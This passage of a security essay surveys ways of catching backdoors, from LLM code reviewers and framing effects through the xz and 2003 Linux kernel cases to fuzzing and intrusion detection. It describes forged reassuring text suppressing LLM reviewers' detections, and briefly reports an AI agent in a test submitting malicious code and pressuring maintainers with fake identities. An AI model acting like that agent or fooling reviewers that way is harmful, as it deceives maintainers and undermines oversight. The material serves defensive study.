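### Language models as reviewers

Researchers can test language models on hundreds of planted flaws, instead of three, without deceiving anybody. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built 208 attacks on ten open-source projects, nearly all written in Python. AI agents studied each project, planted a vulnerability and wrote a program to exploit it. The researchers kept an attack only if the exploit failed on the original code but worked on the altered code, and the project's own tests still passed. Two people then checked each attack for plausibility.

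They tested three reviewing tools, each with two models. The table shows the share of attacks each system detected when the whole attack arrived in one pull request. A review counted as a detection only if it identified what the planted code made possible.

| Tool | Model | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42% |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| Copilot Code Review | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% |
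| Copilot Code Review | GPT-5.4 mini | 64% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% |

The surrounding tool matters as well as the model, since the same model detected between 56% and 67% of the attacks depending on the tool. Splitting an attack over several pull requests, the method used for the backdoor in the compression library xz Utils, made almost no difference on its own, but detection fell when the malicious work was mixed with honest work.

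One of the failures is especially relevant to the argument for general cognition. Many websites let users mark a browser as trusted so that they can skip some checks the next time they log in. The attack removed the user's password from the information that identifies a trusted browser and lengthened the time the site would trust that browser. Together, these edits let someone who had stolen the browser's login cookie keep using it even after the owner reset the password. The reviewing model described both edits correctly, but it took them for deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience and raised no security concern.

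The model had identified what each edit did, but attributed an innocent purpose to it. A more suspicious reader might have asked who would benefit from having both edits at once, which takes a small amount of opponent modelling. Checking the edits against a written rule that resetting a password must cancel every trusted browser would also have exposed the problem, without any thought about attackers. But someone has to have written that rule before the change arrives.

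Most of these models are small, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so the best current reviewers probably do better than 79%. But the percentages measure average performance on a fixed set of 208 attacks, only eight of which used feedback from a reviewer. An attacker who can test the same reviewer in advance will submit something it misses. Wang and colleagues also report no false alarm rate, and a reviewer that flagged every change to a login system would detect many attacks.

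### Rejecting a change for the wrong reason

Wang and colleagues' scoring is stricter than most, because many tests count a review as a success whenever it blocks a bad change. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how much this overstates the reviewer's ability. In one of their cases, a service let users resume an earlier run by giving its identifier, but never checked that the run belonged to their project. An automated reviewer blocked the change over an unrelated concern that secrets might appear in the browser. The author could fix that and resubmit, and the service would still let users into one another's projects.

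In a test on 31 flawed pull requests, CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 24 but named the actual flaw in only 16. Most of the gap came from changes where the flaw was a missing check. CodeRabbit blocked nine of these 14 changes and correctly diagnosed three. A missing line is harder to notice, and to show that it should be there, a reviewer usually has to find similar code that has the check. CodeRabbit diagnosed none of the seven cases in which the evidence lay outside the files that the pull request touched.

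Ordinary tools did worse here than on Wheeler's samples. CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaw without running it, could be used on 21 of the 31 cases. It raised one serious warning, which was about an unrelated issue. Wheeler's contestants had mostly misused features of C, and compilers have the rules of C built in, but no general-purpose tool comes with rules for which users a particular service should let into a particular project.

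Chen and colleagues built their own reviewer, PRGuard, to address the problem of diagnosis. It first gathers related code by fixed rules, before any language model suggests what might be wrong. A model then describes the change and proposes specific vulnerabilities, and a separate call to the model tests each proposal against the code. PRGuard blocks the change only if the evidence supports every step from what an attacker controls to the harm. It also has a list of 21 common ways that protections go missing, which its designers compiled by hand from 14 earlier cases.

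Using a DeepSeek model, PRGuard blocked 22 of the same 31 changes and named the flaw in 22. The comparison favors PRGuard because 12 of the 31 were vulnerabilities it had discovered, with a different model, in projects whose reviewers had missed them. On the other 19, the published figures imply that both systems named the flaw 12 times. CodeRabbit blocked 14 of those 19, so it blocked only slightly more changes than it correctly diagnosed. The gap is real, but its size depends heavily on which cases are included.

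The opposite failure is to identify a flaw but let the change through, as the model that reviewed the trusted-browser attack did. On a larger set of 63 flawed changes, PRGuard with GPT-5.5 named the flaw in 54 but blocked only 43. It also wrongly blocked 5 of 50 harmless changes, and the DeepSeek version blocked 4. Those harmless changes were corrected versions of vulnerable code, so ordinary work should set off fewer false alarms. Even a much lower rate would be a burden on GitHub, where developers merge close to 130 million pull requests a month.

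Chen and colleagues assume that a reviewer cannot infer intent at all. PRGuard therefore treats everything the author of a change supplies as untrustworthy, including comments, documentation and tests, and checks each claim against the rest of the code. Its designers gave it a very limited model of the attacker, which covers what an attacker can write but not who they are or what they want. Because this model is supplied in advance, PRGuard never has to infer an attacker's plans while it runs.

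### Reputation and framing

There is good reason not to let a language model judge the author. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same pieces of code and varied only the surrounding text. In one set of trials, the text attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. In another, it told the model either to verify that the code met security standards or to look for threats. In a third, it included an earlier verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable".

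Let $f(C,S)$ be 1 if a model flags code $S$ in context $C$, and 0 if it does not. With $C^+$ for the reassuring context and $C^-$ for the alarming one, a model is susceptible if

$$\Pr_S[f(C^+,S)=1]-\Pr_S[f(C^-,S)=1]\neq 0$$

A model's chance of flagging the same code depends on the wording of the prompt. All eight models were susceptible. Averaged over the models, the effect was 33.2% for the framing of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. The effect was generally larger for flaws that take some reasoning to see than for those with a recognisable pattern. Contrary to expectation, some models became more suspicious when the author was a senior engineer.

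Alarming wording didn't make the models better at finding flaws. They flagged more of the vulnerable code, but also more of the harmless code, by about the same amount. Often a model changed its verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" but pointed to the wrong problem, the same gap Chen and colleagues described. The models had only ten words to explain each verdict, so they may do better with room to reason. Still, telling a reviewer to be suspicious seems to make it object more readily without improving its understanding.

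An attacker can use forged reassurance to keep a model from flagging problems in code. In a simulated review system, Shahriar and colleagues used this method to suppress up to 97% of the detections a model had previously made, and instructing the models to ignore such material didn't solve the problem.

The defender writes the reviewer's instructions and so controls the task framing, which had the largest effect. The defender can also easily hide the author's name and job title, but this removes information that the kernel maintainers found useful when deciding what to audit. The description of the change is harder to leave out. The attacker writes it, but without it the reviewer has no stated purpose to compare with the code.

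## Catching backdoors by side effects and by comparing copies

A reviewer who compares a malicious change with its description is comparing two things the attacker wrote. The reviewer can avoid this by checking one copy of the source against another, or a program's behaviour this week against its behaviour last week. Such comparisons exposed two of the best-known attempts to put a backdoor into Linux systems before anyone understood the malicious code.

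### Half a second at login

In early 2024, a software developer noticed that logins over SSH were taking a lot of processor time on a pre-release version of Debian, a popular Linux distribution. SSH is the standard way to control a computer remotely. The developer, Freund (2024), reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory misuse. Both symptoms involved liblzma, a compression library from the xz Utils project.

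OpenSSH, the program that handles these logins, doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to report its status to systemd, which manages services on a Linux machine. The systemd library uses liblzma, so compression code was running inside the program that decides who may log in.

Freund recorded which instructions the processor executed in a slow run and a fast one, and looked for where they diverged. The extra time came from a search through the tables of function names in memory. liblzma then replaced a function that OpenSSH calls when checking a login key. Freund had not yet worked out what the replacement did, but thought it probably gave someone access without a valid login.

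At first he assumed that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, but then he found the same problem in the packages that the xz project itself had published. The build instructions in those packages had a line that was missing from the project's public repository. When anyone built the library from the package, this line unpacked a script from compressed files that were supposedly there for testing, and the script added the backdoor. The test files were in the repository too, but the harmful data in them looked like meaningless test input, and nothing there would unpack it.

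The backdoor also resisted inspection. The script added it only during the build of a Debian or RPM package (the two main package formats on Linux), and it stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools. Karcher (2024), a reverse engineer who replied to Freund's post, found no readable text in the code, so searching it for suspicious words would have failed.

Freund needed expert knowledge of how Linux loads and runs programs, but he didn't need a theory about an attacker to start looking. He began to model the attacker only after he had found the backdoor, and this mattered a good deal when he decided whom to tell. The person who had committed the files had been active for weeks and had discussed "fixes" for the resulting errors on mailing lists, so Freund thought a stolen account was the less likely explanation. He therefore warned Debian and the other distributions instead of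 reporting the problem to the xz project.

The Intercept (2024) described the discovery as inadvertent, which is fair. The backdoor was slow because of how its author wrote the search, and a faster version might have reached millions of machines. Looking for side effects is more likely to catch careless attackers than careful ones.

### Two years of useful patches

The attacker had spent more than two years getting into a position to publish that package. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless patch in October 2021. More patches followed, and they still look harmless. One of them fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, a technique for detecting tampered software.

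Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils as an unpaid hobby. From April 2022, accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and pressed for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already", and by the end of the year Tan could add code without anyone's approval.

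In March 2023, Tan had Google's free testing service for open-source software send its bug reports on xz to Tan. In June, an account named Hans Jansen contributed a speed improvement that later gave the backdoor a way to replace functions. Tan then had Google's tests run without the feature this improvement used, citing a technical incompatibility. An honest maintainer could have done any of these things.

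Of everything in the case, this part of the attack best supports the argument for general cognition. A reviewer reading the patches one at a time would have found nothing to object to, because the warning signs were in how people behaved. The complaining accounts had email addresses that appeared nowhere else on the internet, and they made only one demand. Someone who asked who stood to gain from the pressure on Collin might have become suspicious, but would also have had to suspect many real users, since impatient strangers do write to volunteer maintainers. In July 2026, an AI agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

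The trust Tan had won also made side effects easier to explain away. Red Hat's distributions began to show Valgrind errors in liblzma on 4 March 2024, more than three weeks before Freund's warning. Tan published a supposed fix four days later, but the real fix came the next day in new versions of the test files, which Tan claimed to have regenerated so that others could reproduce them. Accounts with no other history then urged Debian to adopt the new release. It helped that Freund kept looking for the cause after a trusted maintainer had offered one.

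### Two extra lines in the Linux kernel

The 2003 attack on the Linux kernel involved far less preparation. The master copy of the kernel's source was in a system called BitKeeper. Some developers disliked BitKeeper, so its maker, BitMover, also published a copy in an older system called CVS. On 5 November, McVoy (2003) told the kernel's mailing list in *BK2CVS problem* that somebody had changed the CVS copy directly.

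The attacker had added two lines to a function that programs call to wait for something. The lines looked like a check that returned an error if a program used an odd combination of options while its user ID was zero, the ID of "root", the user who may do anything on the machine. But the condition contained `current->uid = 0`, with one equals sign instead of two, so it set the ID to zero instead of checking it. Any program that used those options became root. Programs that used the function normally were unaffected, because C evaluates the second half of such a condition only if the first half is true. A developer on the mailing list pointed out that the parentheses around the assignment would also keep GCC, a common compiler, from giving a warning.

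McVoy had posted the two lines to the list without noticing the trick. When others explained it, he answered "Good eyes, I missed that." His company's software had flagged the file anyway. Every night, it exported the BitKeeper source to a CVS copy on one of the company's machines and sent the updated files to the public server. It then compared checksums of the files in both places. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file changes it.

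*The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (Freedom to Tinker, 2013) gives a slightly different account, in which McVoy noticed that the change had no reference to a record of its approval. In his own messages, McVoy also mentions the missing references, but says he used them to work out what had happened after the comparison had flagged the file.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, didn't think the lines could have reached an official release. Developers who merged code through BitKeeper didn't use the CVS copy, and he or others would have read any emailed patch to such an important file. McVoy was less sure, because someone working from the CVS copy could have included the lines in an honest patch without knowing it. His own misreading suggests that reading the patch might not have been enough to catch them.

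BitMover's check relied on its designers to supply a second copy that the attacker had not reached and a rule that the two copies must be identical. It required no understanding of C or of what an attacker might want. If the attacker had inserted the lines into BitKeeper, the export would have copied them and the checksums would have matched.

The xz project had no such rule. Its release packages normally contained some build files that were not in the repository. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* notes that an extra file was therefore not suspicious in itself. A reviewer would have had to compare that file with the standard version used by other projects. Before Freund's warning became public, Arch Linux had switched to building xz directly from the repository, and the operating system Haiku made a similar change two days later.

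### Reproducible builds

Most people run software as an executable, which a program called a compiler has produced from the source code, usually on somebody else's computer. An attacker who breaks into that computer can add a backdoor to the executable without changing the source. Users could detect this by compiling the source themselves and comparing the two executables, but builds of the same source often differ even without tampering, for instance because each includes the time it was built.

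Reproducible builds remove these differences. *Lila* (2026) defines the goal as producing bit-for-bit identical executables from the same source and software environment, regardless of when or on which machine they are built. In 2015, members of Debian started a project to promote the technique, and *Reproducible Builds* (2021) describes their work to make the whole distribution reproducible.

*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that users gain no security from reproducible builds unless independent verifiers rebuild the software and compare the copies, and package managers act on what they find. Very few such verifiers exist, although well-known programs, including the browser Chromium, are already reproducible.

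The technique would have exposed the xz backdoor only if a verifier had built from the repository, which would have produced a clean library that obviously didn't match the distributed one. Rebuilding from the published package would have reproduced the backdoored library bit for bit. Tan could have avoided the mismatch by putting the extra line into the repository as well, but another developer might then have read it.

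### A backdoor with no source code

If every verifier uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all produce the same corrupted executable. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how an attacker could exploit this.

The attack works because programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use each version to build the next. Thompson first gave a harmless example. Suppose programmers want their C compiler to accept `\v` as a symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source and build it with the old compiler. The new compiler accepts `\v`, so they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. Every later version will translate the symbol correctly, even though the number 11 no longer appears in the source.

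A backdoor can persist in the same way. Thompson altered a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result would accept a password of his choice. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration that caused the compiler to insert both alterations whenever it compiled itself. After building this compiler once, he could delete both alterations from the source. The source of the compiler and the login program was then clean, but recompiling either one kept the backdoor in place.

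Thompson concluded, "No amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you". The source no longer contains this backdoor, so a reviewer with general cognition who reads only the source will miss it, just as a simple pattern-matching program will.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, uses a second compiler to produce a copy for comparison. Henry Spencer had posted the basic idea in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler's dissertation identifies the test's assumptions and proves that the test is valid under them. It also reports that Thompson had tried his attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it.

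Let $c_A$ be the compiler under suspicion, as an executable, and $s_A$ its supposed source. Its makers claim to have built $c_A$ with an earlier compiler, the parent, whose source is $s_P$. The tester also needs an unrelated compiler, $c_T$. Write $c(s,k)$ for the executable that compiler $k$ produces from source $s$. The tester compiles twice:

$$\text{stage1}=c(s_P,\,c_T),\qquad \text{stage2}=c(s_A,\,\text{stage1})$$

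and then checks whether stage2 is identical to $c_A$ in every bit.

The stage1 executable and the real parent compiler are both translations of $s_P$, so they should behave the same way. They will look nothing alike, because different compilers turn the same source into different executables. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the result of 2+2. Two compilers will produce different executables from it, but both executables will print 4. Here the program is a compiler and its output is another compiler, so stage1 and the real parent should produce identical results when they compile $s_A$. If $c_A$ contains Thompson's backdoor, stage2 will lack it, unless $c_T$ inserts the same backdoor.

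The proof requires the parent compiler to be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. The tester must also have good reason to believe that $c_T$ contains nothing that would affect the test, though $c_T$ can be slow, unsuitable for everyday use, or even malicious in other ways. If these and a few other assumptions hold and the executables match, $c_A$ does what $s_A$ specifies. A mismatch means that at least one assumption is false, perhaps because of an ordinary bug. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

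John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that programs written independently to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs, so two unrelated compilers may share mistakes. Wheeler replies that the test uses only one pair of inputs, $s_P$ and $s_A$, and that a self-reproducing backdoor is very unlikely to arise twice by accident. This seems right about accidents. An attacker could still corrupt both compilers on purpose, but would also have to corrupt every other compiler a tester might choose. Wheeler adds that a tester could use one that nobody else has seen.

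The person who sets up the test therefore needs to consider only which compilers the attacker could have reached. Neither the person nor the program needs to guess what the backdoor does. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) recommends a different remedy, called bootstrappable builds, in which developers start with a program small enough for people to inspect and build all their other tools from it. Either way, somebody still has to review the source code, because Wheeler's test can prove only that a compiler matches its source, and the source itself may contain a well-disguised backdoor.

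### Comparing old behaviour with new

An ordinary update is supposed to differ from the previous version, so a reviewer can't reject it just because some bits have changed. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) instead compare how the two versions behave. Their tool, Lily, relies on fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs and monitors what happens. The fuzzer randomly changes existing inputs and keeps the changed inputs that reach new parts of the code.

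For each input it keeps, Lily records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. The set of kinds of call in one run is that run's profile. Let $P_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the profiles of the old and new versions on input $x$, and let $S$ be the inputs saved while fuzzing earlier versions. Lily first runs the new version on all of $S$ to find out what is normal for it:

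$$N=\{P_{\text{new}}(s):\ s\in S\}$$

It then fuzzes the new version and flags an input $x$ if

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\notin N\quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{new}}(x)\neq P_{\text{old}}(x)$$

In words, the behaviour must be both atypical of the new version and absent from the old one. Suppose an update makes a program write to a log file in every run. This is new, but Lily doesn't flag it because it is now typical. A rare error message that the program has always been able to produce is atypical, but the old version produces it too. Kokkonis and colleagues measured how often Lily would raise a false alarm with only half of the rule:

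| What Lily flags | False alarms on harmless commits | False alarms on harmless releases |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical behaviour | 14% | 20% |
| New behaviour | 10% | 58% |
| Behaviour that is both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

An attack on vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, shows how the tool works. In 2011, attackers replaced the official release with one in which any username containing ":)" gave whoever typed it full control of the machine. The infected release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files. When Lily tested it, the fuzzer eventually generated a username with those two characters. The server then made a combination of system calls that it had not made on any saved input. The older release did not make those calls when given the same username.

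To locate the cause, Lily took the lines that had run on this input, kept those that the update had changed, and picked out the ones responsible for the unusual calls. This left seven lines in one file, which open a network connection and attach a command line to it. Lily's only test for a backdoor is its rule about system calls, so a person has to decide whether the seven lines are acceptable. But that person no longer has to search through 1,407 lines, and most programmers would easily recognise what the seven are for.

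Kokkonis and colleagues gave Lily ten minutes for each test and repeated every test 20 times. Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of tests on commits and 83% of tests on releases, and it found every backdoor at least once. At the false alarm rate of 0.2%, a project merging ten commits a day would get a false alarm about every seven weeks. For releases, 40 of the 43 false alarms came from two updates to a sound library, both of which Lily blocked every time.

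The detection rates come from only 13 backdoors, because the 50 infected releases contain the same ones as the commits. Three are real and ten are synthetic, from a collection the researchers had assembled for an earlier project. Most of the 13 let an attacker run commands, which requires system calls that an image library, for example, would not normally make. The duplicated line in Apple's code would be harder to catch, because it let an unverified server through and the program would then probably have behaved as it does with any legitimate server. Kokkonis and colleagues accept that a backdoor could in theory always imitate normal profiles, but they expect this to be difficult in practice. Lily did catch a hard-coded password in sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, in all 20 tests on the infected commit.

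Lily also can't flag code that the fuzzer never runs. Across 337 commits that changed code, the fuzzer reached about 32% of the relevant lines on average. Lily found all 13 test backdoors at least once, so they were all in code the fuzzer could reach, and the 90% figure doesn't apply to backdoors in code it doesn't reach. Coverage was much higher with up-to-date versions of the small programs that connect a fuzzer to a project, so updating them may close some of this gap.

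Attackers could also try to change what Lily treats as normal. They might first add harmless code that responds to the secret trigger, wait for the fuzzer to save inputs that contain it, and add the harmful part later. Kokkonis and colleagues simulated a successful attempt by adding 100 such inputs to the saved collection. Detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode, which discards saved inputs that behave differently in the two versions, restored the original detection rates but raised false alarms to about 3% for commits and 18% for releases.

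The researchers did not test Lily on the xz backdoor, which would have been much harder to detect. That backdoor responded only to messages that passed a cryptographic check, and random changes to an input will practically never produce such a message. Tan was also a maintainer and had already weakened the project's fuzzing, and many projects let their maintainers skip automated checks. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore suggest that the platform hosting the code should run Lily, so that a project's maintainers can't turn it off.

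## Detecting intrusions by signature, anomaly and specification

Lily compares two versions of a program before anyone installs the new one. Intrusion detectors make similar comparisons on computers already in use, where the software may be genuine but an attacker gets in over the network or with a stolen password. They record what programs and users do, and raise an alarm when this activity matches a known attack (signature detection), differs from past behaviour (anomaly detection) or breaks a written rule (specification-based detection).

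One attack from the 1990s shows how the three methods differ. Many Unix machines then handled mail with a program called sendmail, which ran as root. Sendmail wrote some details of its work to the system log, and an overlong log entry could overwrite part of the running program. An attacker could use this to insert code that opened a command shell to the network. Anyone who connected to the shell could type commands and control the machine.

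### Matching known attacks

A signature is a stored description of something an attacker does. For the sendmail attack, it might be a string of bytes from the inserted code. The detector searches incoming mail for that string and raises an alarm if it finds a match. Legitimate mail will almost never contain the string, but an attacker can rewrite the code to do the same thing with different bytes.

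A broader signature, such as "sendmail starts a shell", would still match the rewritten attack. It would also match some legitimate activity, because sendmail could use a shell to run a user's chosen program, such as one that answers mail during a holiday. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, points out that whoever writes a signature can easily reduce missed attacks by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Vendors also can't keep the signatures in a commercial product secret, so he expects competent attackers to vary their methods until nothing matches.

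A signature detector doesn't have to model the attacker as it runs, because an analyst has already studied the attack and written down how to recognise it. Signature detectors are weak against new attacks. Axelsson describes tests for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which their detection rates fell sharply on such attacks.

### Learning what is normal

Dorothy Denning proposed in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) that a detector could keep statistical profiles of ordinary behaviour, such as how many pages a user prints in a day. In one version, the detector calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of past measurements, and flags a new value $x$ if

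$$|x-\mu|>d\sigma$$

By Chebyshev's inequality, at most $1/d^2$ of values fall at least $d$ standard deviations from the mean, provided that behaviour doesn't change. For $d=4$ this is 6.25%, though the true share is usually much smaller. In the sendmail attack, a profile of root's usual commands might expose the intruder, but only after they had started typing.

Programs are more regular than people. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, took advantage of this with an analogy to the immune system, which tells the body's own material from foreign material and can respond to a germ it has never met. They defined a program's "self" as the short sequences of system calls it makes in ordinary use. Suppose a program makes these calls in a normal run:

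`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

For each call, the detector stores which calls came one, two and three places later. After `read`, for example, it has seen `mmap` one and two places later and `open` three places later. If the next run has `open` in fourth place instead of `mmap`, four pairs are missing from the database. One of them is `read` followed by `open` two places later. A run of $L$ calls, with a look-ahead of $k$ places, contains

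$$k\left(L-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)$$

pairs. Here that is 18, so the mismatch is 4/18, or 22%.

Forrest and colleagues built a database for sendmail by sending 112 varied test messages. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different database entries. They then traced sendmail during attacks and faults. The table gives the share of sequences that were abnormal, using the longest sequence length they tried.

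| Event | Abnormal sequences |
|---|---|
| Attack that opens a root shell, four runs | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Attack that adds a message to a protected file | 5.2% |
| Attack through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Two attacks that failed | 0.6% and 2.7% |
| Two accounts forwarding mail to each other by mistake | 2.3% |

The shell attack showed up in every run, although the database contained nothing about shells or attackers. This counts against the second premise of the argument for general cognition, that a good reviewer must anticipate whatever the attacker might do. But the experiment covered a few published attacks whose authors had no reason to imitate sendmail's usual behaviour. The mail loop, which wasn't meant to do harm, also scored higher than one run of the shell attack, so no threshold on this measure would separate attacks from accidents. The experiment didn't measure a false alarm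 rate, since the researchers kept adding test messages until normal mail produced no mismatches.

An anomaly detector will miss an attack that resembles normal behaviour. Forrest and colleagues expected theirs to miss intruders who used somebody else's account. They also expected it to miss race conditions, in which an attacker seizes a file after a root program creates it but before the program restricts access to it, because the program itself does nothing unusual. Their database leaves out the details of each call, so opening the password file looks the same as opening a mailbox. Axelsson mentions that if a detector keeps learning, an attacker can slowly train it to treat the attacker's activities as ordinary.

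The immune analogy suggests one defence against imitation. Each site builds its database of normal behaviour from its own software and habits, so an attack that passes at one site may fail at another. An attacker who has practised on their own copy of sendmail doesn't know exactly what is normal on the target machine.

### Writing down what is permitted

In specification-based detection, a person writes rules for what a program may do, and the detector checks each recorded action against them. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) derives the rules from the program's function, the system's security policy and general security concepts. A specification for sendmail might let it read its configuration, write to mailboxes and start certain delivery programs. It would not let sendmail open a root shell to the network, so the detector would raise an alarm the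 first time that happened.

The rule works however the attacker got in. Ko took this approach because signature detection requires knowledge of each vulnerability, and vulnerabilities are often subtle and hard to find. Specification-based detection should also raise fewer false alarms than anomaly detection, because an action can be rare and still permitted. The accidental mail loop, for example, consists entirely of permitted actions.

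Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt developed the method in *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in Distributed Systems* (1997), where they wrote specifications for 15 Unix programs that run with root privileges. Their rules could also cover the timing of actions by several programs, so the detector could catch some race conditions.

The difficulty shifts to writing the rules. Sendmail sometimes needs a shell, so banning shells will stop some users' mail from working, but allowing any shell will let the attack through. The rule writer has to understand sendmail well enough to say which shells are legitimate, and has to revise the rules when the program changes. This takes deep knowledge of one program and a clear idea of what counts as harm, but very little opponent modelling, and none while the detector is running. An intruder with a stolen password can still do anything the password's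 owner is permitted to do.

### The base-rate problem

Attacks are rare compared with everything else a computer does, and this limits all three methods. Axelsson imagined a small office with a few dozen users, whose computers record 1,000,000 events a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, so 20 of the events are malicious. Let $I$ mean that an event is part of an intrusion and $A$ that the detector raises an alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is real is

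$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid\neg I)}$$

Suppose the detector catches 90% of malicious events and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It raises 18 true alarms, and the 999,980 harmless events trigger about 1,000 false ones. Only about 1.8% of its alarms are real.

Catching every malicious event would add only two true alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 would leave about 10 false alarms a day, and 64% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that detectors need a false alarm rate about this low to be useful. In the results he reviewed, the anomaly detectors built on statistical profiles had rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detector in the DARPA tests came close to the required rate, as did two methods that learned from system-call sequences.

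He doubted that people would tolerate even one false alarm for every real one. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that they would already have stopped trusting the equipment at that rate. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an empirical study in which nearly 99% of the alarms reaching security teams were false, which is close to the result of the calculation above. It also cites industry reports that put the share at 40–45%.

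This is true however the reviewer thinks. A person with general cognition who wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand will produce the same 1,000 false alarms. Broader understanding helps here mainly if it lets the reviewer recognise more of the harmless events.

### Why learned detectors disappoint

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why so few working networks used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, when researchers had published many and the same techniques worked well in other fields. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector usually learns only from normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspect.

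Normal activity on a network is also extremely varied. A new program or a broken router can change traffic, and an unusual event is more likely to have a cause like these than to be an attack. Mistakes also matter more than in many other uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may do serious damage. An alarm indicates only that something is unusual, so the analyst still has to work out what happened and whether it matters.

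Sommer and Paxson were less worried about attackers who study a detector to fool it, because this takes considerable effort and expertise, though AI is reducing the need for both. They advised designers to target a narrow, clearly defined kind of attack and to find out exactly what their detector responds to.

### Simple and complex detectors

Many newer detectors use a provenance graph, a record of which processes started which others and what files and network connections each one used. In the sendmail attack, the graph would link sendmail to a shell and the shell to an outside connection. Researchers train a neural network on graphs of ordinary activity, and the detector flags whatever the network predicts badly. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) says that these systems detect attacks well but that false alarms remain a bottleneck.

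Some published results are much less impressive than they appear. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined ThreaTrace, a detector with a published precision (the share of alarms that are real) of 93.8%. They found that only seven of its 994 alarms pointed to something labelled as part of the attack. The higher figure comes from a scoring rule that counts attack-related items as detected if they are within two links of an alarm, and ignores false alarms within two links of an attack-related item. An alarm near an attack might still help an analyst, but in a check on another detector, comparable harmless items were often near the attack too.

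Moon and colleagues also found that four of nine published systems had used the attack labels in the test data to choose a threshold or a version of the model. A defender can't do this, because future attacks aren't labeled in advance. *PIDSMaker* (2026) adds that results can vary considerably between training runs, while most studies report only one run.

Even an honest threshold can be fragile. A common choice is the highest score that the detector gave to any of $N$ harmless items set aside for the purpose. If new harmless items come from the same distribution, the chance that one of them exceeds this threshold is

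$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

Meeting Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 100,000 harmless items, and users would have to keep behaving as before. When Moon and colleagues set one detector's threshold with only part of a day's data, its typical number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned detectors with an allowlist, which flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. The study chose every model and threshold without using data from the test period. The table gives F1 scores on four datasets from a DARPA exercise. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the attack's processes and flags few others.

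| Dataset | Allowlist | Best learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 |

The simple allowlist scored highest every time, but most of the scores are so low that the ranking means little. On Cadets, two of the learned detectors had higher precision than the allowlist, which matters because one reliable alarm can be enough to start an investigation. Guerra and colleagues also cite *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025), in which a lightweight detector called Velox matched or beat more complex systems on many DARPA datasets.

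Theia is the exception. Its records include far more of the programs' paths and commands. On Theia, the most complex detector, Theseus, ranked attack processes much better than the other learned systems. With a lower threshold, its F1 score rose to 0.623 and its false alarm rate was about an eighth of the allowlist's. The researchers found that threshold by trying several on the test data, so a defender might not have chosen it. Still, a model's added complexity seems to help only when the records are detailed.

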